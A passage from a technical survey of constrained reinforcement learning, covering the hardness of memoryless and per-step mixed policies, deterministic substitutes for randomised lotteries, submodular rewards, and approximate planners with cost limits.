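In Gan and Mandal's main example, a process starts in one of two places with equal probability, and both lead to the same junction. One action at the junction earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. The limit allows no future cost after the first starting place but allows 1 after the second. A memoryless policy can therefore never take this action, while a policy with memory can take it whenever the process started in the second place, which is half the time. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately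 best memoryless policy is NP-hard. For policies with memory, their polynomial-time algorithm comes within ε of the best value and exceeds each limit by at most δ. The resulting policy keeps a target for future reward and future cost, updated at each step, instead of its whole history.

### Mixing a given list of policies at every step

An operator may want the best way to combine a short list of trusted policies. If the operator draws one policy at the start, the best probabilities are easy to find because costs and utilities are linear in them. If the operator instead draws a policy at every step, finding the mixture with the lowest expected cost is NP-hard, even without any constraint, as Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2018) prove in *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes*.

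Their proof represents the policies as points, with lines joining some pairs. The agent draws a policy at the first step and again at the second, and it incurs a cost if the two draws are the same or are joined by a line. The best mixture spreads its weight evenly over the largest group of points with no lines between them. If that group has k points, the probability of incurring the cost is 1/k. For five points in a ring, k is 2 and the lowest probability is 1/2. Finding the lowest cost therefore gives k, and computing k is a classic NP-hard problem. A lottery draws one policy at the start and uses it at both steps, so it would always incur the cost. The difficulty comes from combining different policies across the two steps, which a lottery cannot do.

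The 2018 preprint adds that close approximation is also NP-hard. This follows for relative errors, because approximating the largest group within any fixed factor is already NP-hard. The published version, *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in MDPs* (Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2019), focuses on a solvable case, in which the policies visit much the same states and actions.

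Their algorithm searches over weighted sums of the policies' occupancy measures, where the weights add up to 1 but some may be negative. Suppose no policy visits any state-action pair more than twice as often as another policy does, and the best and worst policies have costs of 10 and 14. Doubling the best policy's visit frequencies and subtracting the worst policy's leaves no negative values. The result still satisfies the flow equations, so it is the occupancy measure of a real policy, whose cost is 2 × 10 − 14 = 6. The algorithm has extrapolated past the best policy, in the direction away from the worst.

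When the policies overlap less, some entries become negative and the guarantee weakens. Strong overlap also limits how much better a per-step mixture could be, because its visits then cannot differ greatly from those of the original policies. The algorithm needs data only from the policies on the list, so it never runs an untested mixture while it searches, which is an advantage for safety.

### When the world supplies the randomness

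A deterministic policy can approximate a coin flip if the state contains enough irrelevant detail. For example, a depot that weighs its parcels each morning could run the moderate plan when the total is an odd number of grams and the cautious plan otherwise. This policy uses no randomness, but its expected accidents and value are almost the same as under a fair coin, because the last digit of the weight is unrelated to the danger on the roads.

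*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies an exact version of this idea. It assumes that the probability of being in any particular state is zero, at the start and after every action. This is usually true of a robot whose position varies continuously and is subject to random disturbances. A policy can then divide any region of states into two finely interleaved parts, in any proportion, and act differently in each. The pairs of reward and cost that deterministic policies attain therefore form a convex set, identical to the set for all policies. The frontier is concave, the duality gap is zero, and barring lotteries does not reduce the best reward attainable within the cost limit.

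The fleet's choice on 1 January doesn't qualify if the firm starts every year in the same known state, because a single state can't be divided. A neural network whose output changes smoothly may also be unable to represent a finely striped rule. The striped rule only partly answers the objections to lotteries. An auditor can reproduce every decision from the records, but two nearly identical cases can still get different treatment. The training method of Rozada and colleagues also needs the stronger assumption that a regularised measure of each action's value is concave in the action.

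Schmid and colleagues observe that if the frontier is strictly curved, the best mixed policy is a single deterministic one, so these problems need no substitute for a lottery. The fleet needs lotteries because its frontier is made up of straight segments.

### Utilities with diminishing returns

Some utilities are concave when one adds things but not when one exchanges them. Two cameras watch the same junction, and the value is 1 if at least one of them is on. If the operator switches them on independently with probabilities x₁ and x₂, the expected value is

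F = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

Raising both probabilities together from 0 to t gives 2t − t², which is concave. Switching from one camera to the other, with probabilities 1 − t and t, gives 1 − t(1 − t), which dips from 1 at both ends to 3/4 in the middle. The value dipped similarly for the two depots that chose their delivery times separately.

A utility is submodular if adding an item to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. It is monotone if adding an item never hurts. For monotone submodular utilities, an algorithm that builds a solution in many small steps can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value.

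Let x be the current list of probabilities, which starts at all zeros, and let x* be the best allowed list. The gradient ∇F(x) gives the slope of F at x for each item. Each of the N steps works as follows.

1. Imagine raising every entry of x to at least its level in x*, and call the result z. Because adding items never hurts, F(z) ≥ F(x*).
2. Going from x to z only adds, so F is concave along the way, and its initial slope is at least the total rise. Hence ∇F(x)·(z − x) ≥ F(x*) − F(x).
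3. No entry of z − x is larger than the same entry of x*, and no slope is negative, so ∇F(x)·x* ≥ F(x*) − F(x).
4. The algorithm finds the allowed list y with the largest ∇F(x)·y, which is at least as large as the value for x*, and adds y/N to x.

Each step therefore closes at least 1/N of the remaining gap, apart from an error that vanishes as the steps get smaller. After N steps the gap is at most

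(1 − 1/N)ᴺ × F(x*)

which approaches F(x*)/e. The final list is the average of N allowed lists, so it is allowed too if the constraint is convex. Convexity of the constraint does the same work here as in interpolation, while the weaker form of concavity lowers the guarantee to 63%.

The operator must still turn probabilities into a definite choice of items, which can be done without losing value under a matroid constraint, such as "at most k items" or "at most one item from each group". *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) notes that for these constraints a greedy rule, which repeatedly adds the most useful item, guarantees half of the optimum. Methods based on small steps guarantee 1 − 1/e of the optimum but usually have to evaluate the utility far more often.

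### Diminishing returns along a path

A drone surveying wildlife gains little from photographing the same nests twice, so its reward is submodular in the places it visits. The drone has to fly from one place to the next, so it can't choose places independently, the way an operator can choose where to put cameras.

In *Strong and Compact Policies for Submodular Markov Decision Processes*, Rohwedder and Zenklusen (2026) give an example of how badly the small-steps approach can then mislead. Suppose there are 100 separate routes with 100 stops each, every route has its own colour, and the reward is the number of colours seen. Any single route earns 1. A fair lottery over the routes visits each stop with probability 1/100. Treating the stops as independent gives an expected reward of about 63, which is far more than any policy can earn.

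In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) prove, under a standard complexity assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum for such problems, even when actions have deterministic results. They do guarantee a fraction of 1 − 1/e for nearly deterministic processes in which each place has an action that leads there from anywhere, because the agent can then choose places almost independently. They also guarantee a fraction of 1 − c, where c is the curvature, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far earlier visits can reduce the gain from a new one. For example, if earlier visits never remove more than 30% of a gain, the policy gets at least 70% of the optimum.

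For general problems with H steps, the best earlier guarantee was a fraction of order 1/H. Rohwedder and Zenklusen improve this to order 1/log H. For a journey of 1,000 steps, ignoring constants, this raises the fraction from 1/1,000 to about 1/7. Their algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. The policy needs memory because the value of a place depends on where the agent has been. Each decision uses only about log H selected points from the past.

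### Planners that are only approximately optimal

An approximate planner works well with interpolation. A drone's expected reward is still linear in a lottery drawn before take-off, whatever happens along the path. If a planner finds a risky policy worth at least a fraction α of the best utility without a limit, and the safe policy's utility isn't negative, the lottery between them keeps at least

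α × δ/(δ + ε)

of the best feasible utility. With α = 0.63 and slack equal to excess, that is about 32%.

Approximation is harder to handle with Lagrange multipliers, because the planner must then maximise utility minus a penalty for the constrained quantity. With a penalty of 20 per accident, the fleet's moderate policy has a utility of 80 and a total penalty of 60, so its penalised value is 20. A planner that guarantees 75% of the best utility might return a policy with the same three accidents and a utility of 60, which has a penalised value of 0. Subtracting the penalty reduces the moderate policy's value from 80 to 20 but leaves the planner's error at 20.

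Guaranteeing any positive fraction of the best possible difference between reward and cost can be NP-hard. In *Batched Pandora's Box*, Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues (2026) study a search problem in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps the best prize found. The boxes come in batches, and each batch has a set-up cost. They construct cases in which a batch is profitable only if certain numbers attached to its boxes multiply to an exact target. Finding such a batch is NP-hard, and so is telling whether the best possible profit is zero or positive. An algorithm that guaranteed any positive fraction of the best profit would answer that question.

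Their remedy is to compare a policy that pays discounted costs with the best policy at full cost. When each box can be opened only once, they guarantee

U(π) − αC(π) ≥ α[U(π*) − C(π*)]

with α about 0.52, up to an arbitrarily small error, where U is the expected prize, C is the expected cost and π* is any other policy.

A guarantee of this form would be enough for the method of adjusting prices. If a planner offers it at every price, a firm that wants to charge λ can run the planner at the higher price λ/α, which gives

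U(π) − λC(π) ≥ αU(π*) − λC(π*)

The factor now reduces only the utility of π*, and the cost terms have the same multiplier on both sides. The earlier argument about averaging over rounds then holds with αv(b) in place of v(b), so the average policy's utility approaches at least a fraction α of the best feasible utility while its average excess shrinks towards zero. But that average is a lottery over the rounds, so an operator who bars lotteries cannot use it.
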